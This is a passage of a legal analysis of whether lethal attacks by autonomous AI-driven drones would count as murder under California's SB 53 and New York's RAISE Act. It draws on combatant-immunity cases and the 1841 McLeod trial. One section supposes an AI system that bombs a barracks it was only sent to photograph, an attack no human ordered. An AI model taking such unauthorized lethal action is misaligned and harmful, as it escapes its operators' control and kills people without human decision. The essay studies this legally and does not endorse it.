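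Other critics rejected the office's factual or legal premises. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, argued in a comment on Heller's post that there was no global war against al-Qaeda. If she was right, the attack could not have been lawful conduct of war. The ACLU complained that the office's conclusions depended on facts that other agencies supplied and the public could not see. A law review comment, *Greenlighting American Citizens*, concluded that section 1119 prohibited the killing. A criminal court was unlikely to settle the dispute, because the statute requires a senior Justice Department official to approve any prosecution.

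The dispute about the CIA would matter for the 60 enemy soldiers if the drones had belonged to an intelligence service rather than the army. Under the same-role reading, the imagined human would then be an intelligence officer. On Heller's view, that officer might well be a murderer, while on the office's view, it would depend on whether the government had authorized the operation and whether the operation complied with the law of war.

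### A federal clause with its own hypothetical

The office also considered a federal conspiracy law, section 956(a), whose wording is closer to the crime-analog clause. It forbids people in the United States to conspire to commit an act abroad that "would constitute the offense of murder" if committed in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as an American ship at sea. Like the crime-analog clause, it requires deciding whether an act would be murder if the facts were different.

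The office concluded that the justifications that keep a killing from being "murder" still apply when a killing abroad is treated as if it had happened in American jurisdiction. A lawful attack in Yemen would therefore not become a crime under that hypothetical, even though the office had analysed the justification only for operations abroad. The office thought it would be "surprising" for Congress to have criminalized such an attack so indirectly.

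The analogy supports reading the crime-analog clause as changing only the fact it mentions. But the state clause changes who did the killing, rather than where it happened as the federal clause does, and the justification depends on the killer's authority. The ordinary-person reading treats the killer as a private individual, who has no such authority, so the memorandum helps define murder but doesn't rule that reading out.

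It does make the same-role reading more plausible. Combatant immunity belongs to a person, but the Model Penal Code justifies conduct that "the law governing the armed services or the lawful conduct of war" requires or authorizes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise refer to "the conduct". If the drones' conduct was an authorized military attack, one can argue that it would still be one if a human had done it. Heller's objection still applies, because the justification depends on which organization had the authority and whether that authority extended to the people or machines that did the killing.

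The office also had unusually good evidence of what the drafters of the federal clause wanted. Joe Biden, who introduced it in the Senate in 1995, had said it was "not intended to apply to duly authorized actions" taken for the US government, though his statement does not cover the actions of a foreign army.

### California after the change to section 196

California defines murder in nearly the same words as federal law, and the office cited California's definition as an example of the traditional formula. The killing must be unlawful, and express malice is itself an intention "unlawfully" to kill, according to a California Senate committee analysis. Because *Frye* is a California decision, the office's method applies there almost unchanged.

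The difficulty is that the Penal Code's lists of justifiable homicides do not mention soldiers. Until the end of 2019, section 196 covered "public officers" who killed in certain circumstances, including when necessary to carry out a legal duty. A soldier could have argued that this included fighting a war. The current text, the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 196*, covers only "peace officers" and people helping them at their command. They must be carrying out a court's judgment or using force that complies with section 835a, the state's standard for police use of force. Soldiers are not ordinarily peace officers, so they can no longer make that argument.

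Soldiers may never have needed section 196. The California Court of Appeal cited sections 196 to 198 for other lawful killings, such as those committed in defending a home or suppressing a riot, but it cited the Perkins and Boyce treatise for killing an enemy in war. It also said that the code's examples of excuse and justification were not the only ones. The soldier's justification therefore seems to come from the common law, the rules developed by judges, and to form part of what "unlawful" means in section 187. The legislature kept that word when it rewrote section 196.

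The purpose of the change supports the same conclusion. Legislators were tightening the rules on police shootings, and they would probably have said so if they had also meant to make soldiers guilty of murder for killing in war. The office had reasoned similarly about Congress and the murder in South Korea.

Still, the footnote is weak support, because Frye was not a soldier and the appeal court mentioned war only to illustrate its argument that judges need not explain every possible defence to every jury. A later court could decide that the legislature's list is now complete. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that a soldier who fired at an invading army in California would have no public authority justification under state law.

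*Frye* is less helpful to a developer who knows little about an attack. In a California trial, the prosecution does not have to disprove a justification until the defendant raises it or there is some evidence for it. A developer who knows only that its model has killed 60 people would be sensible to treat the killings as unlawful until it has some evidence of a justification, such as reports that the dead were enemy soldiers. The reporting rules do not expressly adopt this approach, but it fits their short deadlines.

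### New York's separate defence

New York defines murder differently. The usual form of second-degree murder there is intentionally causing another person's death, and the definition doesn't mention unlawfulness. On that wording alone, a soldier who deliberately killed an enemy would be covered.

Article 35 of New York's Penal Law in effect supplies the missing word "unlawful" by making justification a defence to any offence. Section 35.05 provides that conduct that "would otherwise constitute an offense" is "justifiable and not criminal" if the law requires or authorizes it, or if a public servant performs it in the reasonable exercise of official powers. The Office of Legal Counsel cited this section as an example of the public authority justification in state law. It also warned that a statute without the word "unlawful" can still leave room for authorized government conduct.

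One could object that a defence is separate from the crime, so a justified killing still "constitutes" murder even if the killer escapes conviction. In *People v. McManus* (1986), New York's highest court held that a defendant could plead justification against a charge of murder through depraved indifference to life. The court said that justification does not negate an element of the crime, which supports the objection. But it also said that justification makes the use of force "entirely lawful". That is hard to reconcile with calling the same conduct "the crime of murder", especially when it is "not criminal" under section 35.05.

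It is less certain that section 35.05 covers soldiers. New York's definition of "public servant" concerns state and local government, so a member of a foreign army would have to show that the killing was authorized "by law", and the section does not specify whose law. New York also did not adopt the Model Penal Code's wording on the lawful conduct of war, although the office noted that Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas followed the Code's recommendation. American forces could point to federal law, but the army in the example would have to persuade a court to recognize the authority of the army's government, an issue New York's courts faced as early as the 1841 trial of Alexander McLeod.

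### Assault

If the drones had seriously injured all 60 soldiers and killed none, the developer would have to consider assault. California defines assault as "an unlawful attempt" to injure someone violently, with the present ability to do so. Under the jury instruction that the court approved in *Frye*, any use of force was unlawful unless it was excusable or justifiable. A court in the territory of New Mexico had interpreted "unlawful" in an assault statute the same way in 1907.

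New York's assault statutes, like its murder statute, generally omit the word "unlawful." Article 35's justification defense applies to them too, and in *McManus* the court saw no reason to limit that defense to particular crimes involving force.

Murder and assault need to treat lawful killing in war the same way. Most people killed by a missile have also been assaulted with it, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the killing were not "murder" but the same attack still counted as "assault", the developer would have to report it anyway.

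### What the federal exclusion implies

The federal exclusion lends some support to the ordinary-person reading, but it is also the main argument against the view that "murder" already leaves out lawful killing in war. Courts try not to interpret one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless, so they might infer that the legislatures thought a soldier's lawful killing would be "murder" unless they excluded it.

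The exclusion has many other uses, however. Besides lawful federal cyberattacks, it covers expert-level help in creating nuclear weapons, which the federal government designs lawfully. Without it, a company whose model helped a national laboratory with a warhead might have had to assess and publish the risk as catastrophic.

Even for killings, the exclusion means that if an American military operation was lawful, a developer need not decide which human to imagine in the AI's place or where that person's justification comes from. Legislatures often write an express exception for something that a general rule would probably have protected anyway. The memorandum itself treated express statutory permission as making the public authority justification unnecessary, not as evidence that the justification did not exist.

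The history of SB 53 is another reason not to read much into the federal exclusion, which looks more like an attempt to reassure opponents than a considered view about whether soldiers commit murder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others in that group concern publicly available information and losses in share value. New York's exclusion is even weaker evidence, because the legislature was copying California. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* has the same exclusion in nearly the same place.

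A critic could reply that by excluding only the federal government's lawful activity, the legislatures implied that the definition covers the lawful activity of other governments. That is a fair inference, but it need not apply to murder. Even if a foreign soldier's lawful killing was never murder, the word "federal" still has an effect on cyberattacks. The definition covers a foreign navy's lawful cyberattack if nobody supervised it and enough people died, but it excludes the same attack by the American navy.

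## Lindh, Hamidullin and Nisour Square: who is immune for killing in war

The Office of Legal Counsel could leave combatant immunity aside in 2010 because American officials had authority from the US government. Soldiers of a foreign army lack that authority, so they would normally rely on immunity in an American court. Federal courts have considered who has immunity in several prosecutions arising from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, none of which involved an AI system. No defendant won immunity, so the cases are better evidence of who lacks it than of who has it.

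### The treaty rules

Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 lists who becomes a prisoner of war when captured. The list includes members of a state's armed forces, members of militias and resistance movements that belong to one side and meet four conditions, and members of regular forces loyal to a government the enemy does not recognize. Under Article 87, a captor may impose on these prisoners only the penalties its own soldiers would face for "the same acts". This resembles the same-role reading, because it compares the prisoner with a soldier rather than a civilian.

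Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, is more direct. Article 43 defines a party's armed forces as all organized forces that are under a command responsible to that party and subject to a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Members of these forces, except medics and chaplains, are combatants and have "the right to participate directly in hostilities".

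Soldiers who violate the law of war generally remain prisoners of war after capture, but they have no immunity for the violation.

### Lindh and the four conditions

John Walker Lindh, an American, joined the Taliban in mid-2001, when it controlled most of Afghanistan. According to the indictment, he trained at an al-Qaeda camp, declined an invitation to carry out attacks abroad, and went to the front to fight the Taliban's Afghan opponents. He stayed there after American forces entered the war, and surrendered in November. Prosecutors charged him with ten offences, including conspiracy to murder Americans. Lindh asked the court to dismiss that charge because he had been a Taliban soldier.

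In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States v. Lindh* (2002), Judge T. S. Ellis accepted that combatant immunity exists and that the Third Geneva Convention makes it part of American law. An enemy state may punish a soldier's acts of war, he wrote, only if they violate the law of war or have nothing to do with the conflict. But he held that immunity belongs only to members of a force that meets four conditions:

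- a commander is responsible for the people under them;
- members wear a fixed, distinctive sign that others can recognize at a distance;
- members carry their weapons openly;
- the force conducts its operations in accordance with the laws and customs of war.

Ellis found that the Taliban met only the third condition, carrying arms openly. It had no regular system of command, its fighters wore no uniforms or insignia, and it regularly attacked civilians. President George W. Bush had already determined that Taliban fighters were unlawful combatants. Ellis rejected the government's argument that courts could not review that determination, but he gave it great weight and found it reasonable. Days later Lindh pleaded guilty to other charges, so no jury considered the alleged conspiracy to murder.

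The Convention lists the four conditions only in its paragraph on militias and resistance movements, and Lindh argued that the Taliban was a regular army. Ellis replied that it would be absurd if a force with no uniforms and no chain of command could gain immunity by calling itself regular. The law professor Rachel VanLandingham, a defence expert in a later Taliban case, disagreed in Articles of War's *United States v. Najibullah Symposium*. She argued that states expect their armies to meet the four conditions, but that soldiers do not lose immunity simply because their army as a whole fails to meet them.

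This disagreement could affect a developer whose customer is an army with a bad record. Ellis noted that immunity depended on the Taliban's conduct, whether or not Lindh had personally broken the law of war. If he was right, soldiers in an army that regularly massacres civilians have no immunity, even when they attack a legitimate target. The developer in the example would then have to assess the army's general conduct as well as the attack on the 60 soldiers. If VanLandingham was right, only the attack would matter, as long as the customer was a state's army.

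### Hamidullin and the kind of war

Irek Hamidullin, a former Russian army officer, fought with the Taliban and the Haqqani network, an allied militant group. In 2009 he planned and took part in an attack on an Afghan Border Police post, and was the only attacker to survive. In 2015 a federal jury in Virginia convicted him of charges that included attempting to kill American personnel and destroy American military helicopters. The judge imposed several life sentences.

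The trial judge had denied Hamidullin immunity because the Taliban did not meet the conditions for militias. In *United States v. Hamidullin* (2018), the Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions two to one, for a different reason. The majority held that prisoner-of-war status and the immunity that comes with it exist only in an international armed conflict, which is a war between states. In a non-international armed conflict, such as a civil war, captured fighters have a right to humane treatment and a fair trial in a regular court, but no immunity.

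The war in Afghanistan began in 2001 as a conflict between states. The majority reasoned that this changed after the Taliban lost power and Hamid Karzai's new government asked foreign forces to stay. By 2009 the United States was helping the Afghan government fight insurgents, and no two states were fighting each other.

Hamidullin relied on the Convention's category for soldiers loyal to an unrecognized government. The Convention's drafters had been thinking of Charles de Gaulle's Free French, who kept fighting Germany after France signed an armistice. The majority distinguished the Free French because the Allies had recognized de Gaulle's authority, whereas no country recognized the Taliban as Afghanistan's government by 2009. It also rejected a version of the public authority justification that would cover anyone fighting for a rival claimant to power, noting that even Islamic State fighters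 could then claim immunity.

Judge Robert King dissented. He would have sent the case back for the executive branch to decide Hamidullin's status and explain its decision, and he did not himself conclude that Hamidullin was immune. In 2002 President Bush had classified the war with the Taliban as international while denying its fighters prisoner-of-war status. By the time of the appeal, the government no longer classified the war as international but still denied the fighters that status. King thought the courts should not settle the question before the executive had taken a clear position. He added that a president might choose to treat Hamidullin as a prisoner of war in the hope that enemies would treat captured Americans the same way. The majority answered that interpreting treaties is the courts' job.

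VanLandingham raised a serious objection to the majority's approach. She argued that the Taliban never stopped fighting or gave up its claim to govern, and so had a stronger connection to its state than de Gaulle had to his. If a new government ends the international conflict, an invader can take away enemy soldiers' immunity by installing one, even though the same people are still fighting. The majority answered that the conflict can remain international after a new government is installed if other countries still recognize the ousted one. But a soldier's immunity then depends on which government other countries choose to recognize.

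The courts have so far followed the majority's view. Haji Najibullah was a Taliban commander whose fighters killed three American soldiers and their interpreter in 2008. According to the summary in Articles of War, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected his claim to immunity in November 2024. She found that the war had become non-international "certainly before 2008, and perhaps as early as the summer of 2002". Najibullah later pleaded guilty to hostage taking and to supporting terrorism that resulted in death, and Failla sentenced him to 42 years in prison (Justice Department, *Former Taliban Commander Sentenced To 42 Years In Prison For Hostage Taking*).

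A developer would find this test hard to apply within a reporting deadline. More than 20 years after the Taliban fell, a federal judge could only place the change in the war within a range of several years. During a regime change, a developer with 72 hours to report under New York's law might not know whether the soldiers using its model still had immunity.

### Whether immunity makes the killing lawful

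If immunity only prevents a trial, a soldier's killing might still be "murder" under the crime-analog clause. Ellis gave some support to that view when he called immunity an affirmative defence that Lindh had to prove and that does not simply negate an element of the crime. But the burden of proof is weak evidence of what makes an act criminal, and courts have not been consistent about who bears it here. Failla assumed, without deciding, that the government had to disprove Najibullah's immunity.

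The older sources favour the view that the killing is lawful. Ellis quoted the Lieber Code, the Union Army's rules in the American Civil War, under which a soldier's killings in war "are not individual crimes or offenses". Article 43's "right" to take part in fighting would also make little sense if every use of it were murder. In *Hamidullin*, the majority treated status as affecting whether conduct was lawful. Hamidullin had argued that the statute on destroying aircraft did not cover lawful military action, and the majority replied that his conduct was not lawful because he was not a lawful combatant.

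It seems better, then, to treat immunity as a sign that the killing is not murder. That helps a developer that supplies an army but hurts one that supplies a rebel group, because under the majority's reasoning a fighter who lacks the right status cannot make an attack lawful by choosing only military targets. The Office of Legal Counsel had been more lenient toward the CIA, whose officers also lacked immunity, but it could rely on the authority of the American government.

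### Nisour Square and private contractors

On September 16, 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. Their convoy had gone there against orders after a car bomb exploded near an American diplomat. According to the Justice Department's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*, the guards killed 14 unarmed civilians, including boys aged 9 and 11, and injured at least 17 others. WTKR's *Jury finds ex-Blackwater contractors guilty in 'outrageous' Nusoor Square shooting* (2014) reports 17 deaths, 14 of them unjustified under the rules on deadly force for security contractors in Iraq.

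Prosecutors charged Nicholas Slatten with first-degree murder for killing the driver of a white Kia with what the government said was the first shot. They charged Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard with voluntary manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. The jury convicted all four in October 2014. Slatten received a life sentence, and the others each received 30 years and a day.

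In *United States v. Slatten* (2017), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial for Slatten because the trial judge should have let the jury hear a colleague's statements that he, not Slatten, had fired first. The court also held that the 30-year mandatory minimum was unconstitutionally harsh in this case. Slatten's first retrial ended without a verdict, but the jury in the second convicted him of murder in 2018, and he again received a life sentence. The other three received new sentences of about 12 and a half to 15 years, according to the Justice Department's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019).

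President Donald Trump pardoned all four on December 22, 2020. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cited their military service and a recent disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. UN News (2020) reported that UN human rights experts said the pardons violated American obligations under international law. A pardon relieves someone of the consequences of a conviction without making the killing lawful, so a developer could not avoid the crime-analog clause by predicting that a president would pardon a human who did the same thing.

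The guards were tried as civilians in federal court, under a statute covering contractors who support the Defense Department's work overseas. They argued on appeal that guarding diplomats did not count as supporting that work, but the court rejected the argument. They did not claim combatant immunity in that appeal, and it would not have helped them, because the law of war also forbids soldiers to shoot unarmed civilians. The case is only weak evidence on whether a contractor who kills enemy soldiers would be immune.

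The Nisour Square case is more useful as an example of how a court applies a hypothetical clause. The statute covers conduct abroad that would be a serious crime if it had happened in a place under special federal jurisdiction. The court treated the shooting as if it had happened in such a place but changed no other facts, so the defendants were still contractors guarding diplomats in Iraq. Like the al-Aulaqi memorandum's treatment of the conspiracy law, this supports changing only the fact that a clause mentions.

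The verdicts also show how much can depend on a killer's state of mind. Most of the convictions were for voluntary or attempted manslaughter, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists manslaughter. Prosecutors had accused Slough, Liberty and Heard of killing intentionally in the "heat of passion", which traditionally reduces murder to manslaughter because strong emotion can overwhelm a person's judgment. Software does not panic or lose its temper, so if an unsupervised AI system shot 60 civilians in the same way, it would be hard to justify giving the imagined human that emotion. The shooting might well count as murder.

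### Whether an AI system can be a combatant

An AI system could meet most of the four conditions from *Lindh*. An army can put a drone under an officer's command, paint its flag on the wings, mount the missiles in plain view and program it to obey the law of war. But Article 4 covers "persons", and under the Lieber Code a man became a belligerent by taking a soldier's oath. A drone has taken no oath, and an army that captures one can keep or dismantle it without deciding whether to try it.

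The US military treats an autonomous weapon as equipment. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not on weapons, which are objects. The department's policy on autonomous weapons likewise requires the people who authorize, direct or operate them to comply with the law of war. If a weapon cannot have legal duties, it is hard to see how it could have a soldier's privileges. Heller (2023) gives the Phalanx, an automatic defensive gun used on ships, as an example of an autonomous weapon. Navies have long used automatic defensive weapons of this kind without treating them as members of the crew.

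Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) examined whether existing law could treat autonomous weapons like ordinary weapons, human combatants, child soldiers or animals used in combat. She concluded that none of these comparisons works well enough to transfer a whole body of rules, and that states need new law. In a shorter piece for Just Security, she pointed out that both supporters and opponents of a ban switch between comparing the systems to weapons and comparing them to combatants. Supporters argue that the systems cannot follow the rules for combatants, but also that states can ban them under a treaty on weapons. Opponents reply that the systems can comply with the law on weapons, and also that they may be more humane than soldiers. Crootof admitted that her own writing had added to this confusion.

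The four comparisons lead to different results for immunity. If an AI system is treated as a weapon, only the people who use it can be immune. A human combatant is immune because they belong to an army, and a machine cannot belong to one in the legal sense. A child soldier of 14 in a state's army can be a combatant even though recruiting the child was illegal, so immunity evidently does not require an adult's judgment or full responsibility for one's actions. The main obstacle for a machine is therefore that it is not a person, rather than that it lacks these qualities. A military dog can act on its own and surprise its handler, but an enemy who wanted to try someone for what the dog did would look at the handler's status.

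Crootof also warned that these comparisons encourage people to imagine an autonomous weapon as a single object with a body. In the drone example, one model might choose the targets from a data centre while 20 drones carry the missiles, and a customer might replace the model halfway through the war. It would then be hard to say which part was the "combatant".

The crime-analog clause replaces the model with a human, so no one has to give the machine a status, and the model's own inability to be a soldier does not decide whether a killing was murder. The ordinary-person reading therefore needs a better argument than "software can't have combatant immunity, so this was murder", such as the federal exclusion or the absence of any reference to the user's status.

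### The same 60 deaths with different operators

If the army was fighting another state and complied with the law of war, the imagined human under the same-role reading is a soldier with immunity. If the army was fighting rebels in its own country, immunity does not apply, even to the government's soldiers. They would need a justification under their own country's law, such as one similar to public authority. The developer might reach the same conclusion, but would need a different legal argument and probably advice from a lawyer in that country.

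Suppose a rebel group runs the drones and kills 60 government soldiers in a civil war. A developer is unlikely to sell to rebels knowingly, but rebels could download a model it had released publicly. All three readings make the killings murder, because the imagined rebel has no immunity and the group has no legal right to attack. This is true even if the rebels spared every civilian and treated their prisoners well. A group is an exception if it belongs to a state at war with another state and meets the four conditions. VanLandingham also argued that a foreign state's overall control of a group can make a conflict international, which might let a rebel group qualify for immunity.

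A private company is harder to classify because its status depends on what it does for the army. Contractors who accompany an army, such as supply workers, can be prisoners of war under Article 4, but they do not have a soldier's right to fight. If the company's employees launch and manage the drones, the imagined human under the same-role reading is probably a civilian, which would make the killings murder. The army could avoid this by making the employees members of its forces, or by having its own soldiers launch the drones while the company only maintains them.

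| Who operates the drones | Ordinary-person reading | Same-role reading | Deployer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army fighting another state | Murder | Not murder | Not murder |
| An army fighting rebels | Murder | Depends on the law of the army's country | Depends on the law of the army's country |
| A rebel group | Murder | Murder | Murder |
| A company hired by an army fighting another state | Murder | Probably murder | Not murder if the army counts as the deployer |
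| A company acting for itself | Murder | Murder | Murder |

The table assumes that the 60 were lawful targets and that nobody at the company was acting in self-defence. If the drones had deliberately attacked civilians, the killings would be murder in every row.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Suppose the army sends the drones to photograph an enemy barracks, and the system bombs it instead. The 60 soldiers inside are lawful targets and no civilians are nearby. A commander could properly have ordered the attack, but none did.

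No court decision seems to deal directly with a human soldier who does this. The best guide is the rule Ellis stated in *Lindh*, which allows an enemy to punish a soldier's act of war only if it violated the law of war or was unrelated to the conflict. He did not add that a superior must have ordered the act. Under the Lieber Code, too, a soldier's protection began when a government armed him and he took the oath, and did not depend on each later order. It would also be odd for the enemy's courts to enforce his own army's chain of command.

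So a soldier who bombed the barracks without orders would probably keep immunity. His own army could court-martial him for disobedience, which is a different offence from murder. The four conditions do not change this, because they concern the force as a whole. An army has a responsible command even if one of its pilots ignores it, although this would be harder to argue if its pilots often did so.

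A soldier who used the war as cover to kill a personal enemy could lose immunity because the killing was unrelated to the conflict. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, if individuals break an armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may also demand their punishment. So the soldier's position would be much worse if the army had grounded its drones because the two sides had agreed to stop fighting than if it had grounded them to save fuel.

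On the same-role reading, the drones' attack was therefore probably not murder. Immunity comes from belonging to the army rather than from a particular assignment, so a reconnaissance pilot who bombed a barracks would still have it, even though bombing is not that pilot's role. The public authority justification is weaker here, because it is hard to say that an army authorized something it told nobody to do. On the deployer reading, the army was entitled to attack the barracks, but a critic could fairly reply that the right belonged to the army, which had not chosen to use it. On the ordinary-person reading, the attack is murder, as it was in the case where the army ordered it.

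Crootof's earlier article *War Torts* considers who would be liable if an autonomous weapon resembled a soldier who had gone rogue. Whoever deployed it would be directly liable only for a serious violation they ordered or directly contributed to. When the targets are lawful, there may be no violation. Quite possibly nobody in the army would have committed a crime by deploying the system, even though 60 people died in an attack no human chose.

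The developer would still probably have to report it. A system that bombs a barracks it was sent to photograph has arguably evaded its user's control, and the loss-of-control routes do not depend on whether the killings were murder. The company could argue that the army's instructions were vague and that the system interpreted them broadly. If that argument succeeded, the attack would look less like disobedience and more like the original example, in which the army let the system choose its own targets.

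## The McLeod trial of 1841: foreign soldiers and state murder law

In 1841 New York tried Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, for a murder committed during a British military raid. Britain declared that the raid was an official act and that no American court could try anyone for taking part. New York's Supreme Court refused to release him. Its reasons bear on whether a killing by a foreign army can be "murder" under state law, and on how a lawful killing differs from one that the courts merely cannot try.

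### The raid and the arrest

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, held Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The American steamer *Caroline* carried supplies to them. On the night of December 29, a British force under Commander Andrew Drew crossed the river, found the ship at Schlosser, New York, and set it on fire. An American, Amos Durfee, died in the attack.

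According to *The case of Alexander McLeod* (Watt, 1931), the two governments treated the raid as a public act from the start, and the United States demanded redress from Britain in May 1838. But New York began arresting individual Canadians for murder and arson, and its officers arrested McLeod in November 1840. He was well known on the American side, where he had gathered information about the rebels. When a judge granted him bail, a crowd aimed a cannon at his cell to stop him from leaving.

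Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded McLeod's release. In a letter of March 1841 he made two separate claims. The first was that the raiders had performed a public duty for which foreign courts could not hold them "personally and individually answerable". The second was that the raid was "a justifiable employment of force" in defence of British territory. The first claim would prevent New York from trying anyone for Durfee's death even if it was murder, while the second would mean that it was not murder.

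Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, accepted that New York should not try McLeod. But the president had no power to drop a state prosecution, and Governor William Seward would not do so. With Webster's help, McLeod's lawyers applied for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court decides whether a prisoner's detention is lawful.

### Why the court refused to release him

A grand jury had already indicted McLeod, and the court held that it could not use habeas corpus to examine his guilt. His lawyers therefore had to show that New York had no power to try him. They argued that the raid was an act of war, so it was a matter for the two governments.

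Writing for the court in *People v. McLeod*, Cowen rejected this because there had been no war. He accepted that a war could be lawful without a formal declaration and could consist of a single attack on another country's fleet. But a government with the power to make war had to authorize it and direct it against the other nation. Britain had not attacked the United States as a nation. Its quarrel was with its own rebels and the private Americans helping them, and both governments said they had remained at peace.

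Cowen reasoned that without a war, British soldiers had no more authority in New York than other visitors. A New York sheriff whose duty is to hang a condemned man at home would be a murderer if he carried out the sentence in Canada. Britain's later approval could not "turn that into lawful war which was murder in time of peace". Cowen also rejected self-defence, because the *Caroline* had tied up for the night and was not attacking anyone. He compared the raiders to a man who expects his neighbour to attack him, breaks into the neighbour's house and kills him in bed.

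Near the end of the opinion, Cowen considered a soldier who had killed in an actual war between nations. He wrote that New York could still try this soldier, but "the jury will acquit him", because the judge would tell the jury to follow the law of nations, which is part of the common law. He called acting under public authority a "matter of justification" and compared the soldier to the public executioner.

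Cowen explained that foreign courts cannot try an ambassador because the job requires that privilege, not because the ambassador is guiltless. An ambassador who murders someone has therefore still committed a crime, whereas a soldier who kills lawfully in war has not, even though a court can try the soldier. The crime-analog clause depends on whether the conduct "would constitute the crime", so a developer can rely on the soldier's justification but not on the ambassador's privilege.

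### What contemporaries answered

The *Review of the Opinion of Judge Cowen* (1841), by an anonymous "Citizen of New York", agreed with Cowen that New York had jurisdiction, but argued that the real issue was guilt. It gave the example of a British soldier who had attacked Buffalo in an earlier war and returned in peacetime. If New York charged him with murder, he would argue that the law of nations justified the killing, without disputing the court's power to try him.

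The reviewer disagreed with Cowen about when that justification applies. He drew on the same writers on international law to argue that soldiers commit no personal crime in any hostilities that their government authorizes, unless the attack has no apparent cause and is only for plunder. He was willing to concede that the raid had violated American territory without adequate cause, but he pointed out that many wars begin that way and nobody punishes the soldiers for it. On this view, Britain owed the United States redress, but McLeod was innocent even if he had been there.

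The reviewer's objection is strong where two states are fighting. The law of war today also separates a soldier's right to fight from the government's right to start the war. But outside war the reviewer's test would protect far too much. If a government sent agents to kill its critics in a peaceful country, the test would protect them as long as the government supplied an apparent cause. Cowen had anticipated this problem with the example of Charles IX of France, who ordered the massacre of French Protestants. If the king had also ordered his subjects to kill Protestants in England, an English court would hardly have accepted his order as a defence.

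Another review, *Case of Alexander McLeod*, published in Boston in September 1841, called the judgment "extraordinary" and expressed concern that it would not do the country credit abroad. According to the newspaper report *Twenty-Seventh Congress*, Senator James Buchanan criticized Webster because he thought Webster had acted under a British threat.

### The acquittal and the 1842 Act

The trial opened in Utica on October 4, 1841. Britain had instructed Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod. President John Tyler told Fox that he would then refuse him a passport, to gain time for talks. McLeod argued that he had not been on the raid. Many witnesses placed him in Canada that night, and the jury acquitted him after 20 minutes, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. The Society repeats the story that McLeod had boasted of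 killing an American, but Watt found the evidence unconvincing. He suggested that some witnesses might have mistaken McLeod for his brother Angus, who reportedly took part.

Because McLeod had an alibi, the jury did not have to decide whether killing Durfee was murder. The arrests continued, and in the spring of 1842 officers in Lockport twice detained another Canadian over the raid.

In August 1842, Congress's *An Act to provide further remedial justice* let federal judges intervene when a state detained a citizen and resident of a foreign country for something done on a foreign government's orders or with its approval. The judge had to release the prisoner if the law of nations entitled them to it, and any further state proceedings over the same conduct were void. The modern federal habeas statute contains nearly the same provision.

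The Act provided for the release of prisoners but did not make any killing lawful. A prisoner could rely on any "right, title, authority, privilege, protection, or exemption" under the law of nations. That wording covers both justifications and immunities, so a release does not by itself show whether the prisoner committed a crime.

### Whether the decision is still good authority

The 1842 Act removed most of the decision's practical effect, since a prisoner in McLeod's position can now ask a federal judge to release him before a state trial. No higher court reviewed Cowen's reasoning, because the acquittal ended the case, and his court was not New York's highest. His account of war is also out of date, because the law of war now applies whenever states fight each other, even if neither government says it is at war.

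The decision's treatment of foreign officials still has some support. *Brief of Professors of Public International Law and Comparative Law* (Keitner, Freitas and colleagues), filed in the Supreme Court case *Samantar v. Yousuf*, called *McLeod* "important" and cited it among early cases that denied officials blanket immunity. *The Forgotten History of Foreign Official Immunity* (Keitner, 2012) found that in the eighteenth century, too, a claim to have acted officially could be a defence but did not automatically prevent a court from deciding a case.

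The Supreme Court decided in *Samantar* that the common law governs the immunity of individual foreign officials. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Official Immunity* explains that even officials without diplomatic or similar status are now immune from suits over acts performed in an official capacity. This rule is closer to Fox's position than to Cowen's. However, most American decisions concern civil suits, and international lawyers disagree about whether this immunity covers violence in the country that wants to prosecute.

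The NATO Status of Forces Agreement also protects allied soldiers stationed in the United States, by giving the country that sent them the first right to try them for offences arising from their official duties. The rule decides which country holds the trial, and would be unnecessary if everything a soldier did on duty were lawful.

One test for distinguishing an immunity from a justification is whether the foreign government can waive it. If a government waives an official's immunity, a court can then convict the official for the same act. A justification can't be waived, because a lawful killing remains lawful whatever the government later says. By this test, most of what now protects foreign officials from state prosecution is immunity, which doesn't help a developer under the crime-analog clause. Combatant immunity is an exception if, as the older sources suggest, it reflects a soldier's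 right to fight.

### An ally at war

Suppose the army in the drone example belongs to an American ally at war with another state. The United States is not taking part, and the 60 enemy soldiers die on their own side of the front. The federal exclusion doesn't apply, because an ally's strike is not an activity of the federal government, even if the president supports the war. The developer has to argue instead that the strike is not "murder".

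*McLeod* supports that argument under the same-role reading. An allied soldier who carried out the strike would have been acting in a war between nations, and Cowen would have told a jury to acquit. His reasoning also suggests that the law of nations can supply the authority for a justification under New York law. A foreign government's order has no force in New York by itself, but the law of nations authorizes a soldier's conduct in war, and New York's courts can apply that law. In California, the decision could help a developer argue that the "valid public authority" mentioned in *People v. Frye* includes the authority of a foreign state at war, though California's courts don't have to follow a New York case.

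The deployer reading gives the same answer, since the law of war entitled the ally to attack. *McLeod* does not help under the ordinary-person reading, because Cowen's justification depends on the killer being a soldier, and that reading excludes this fact.

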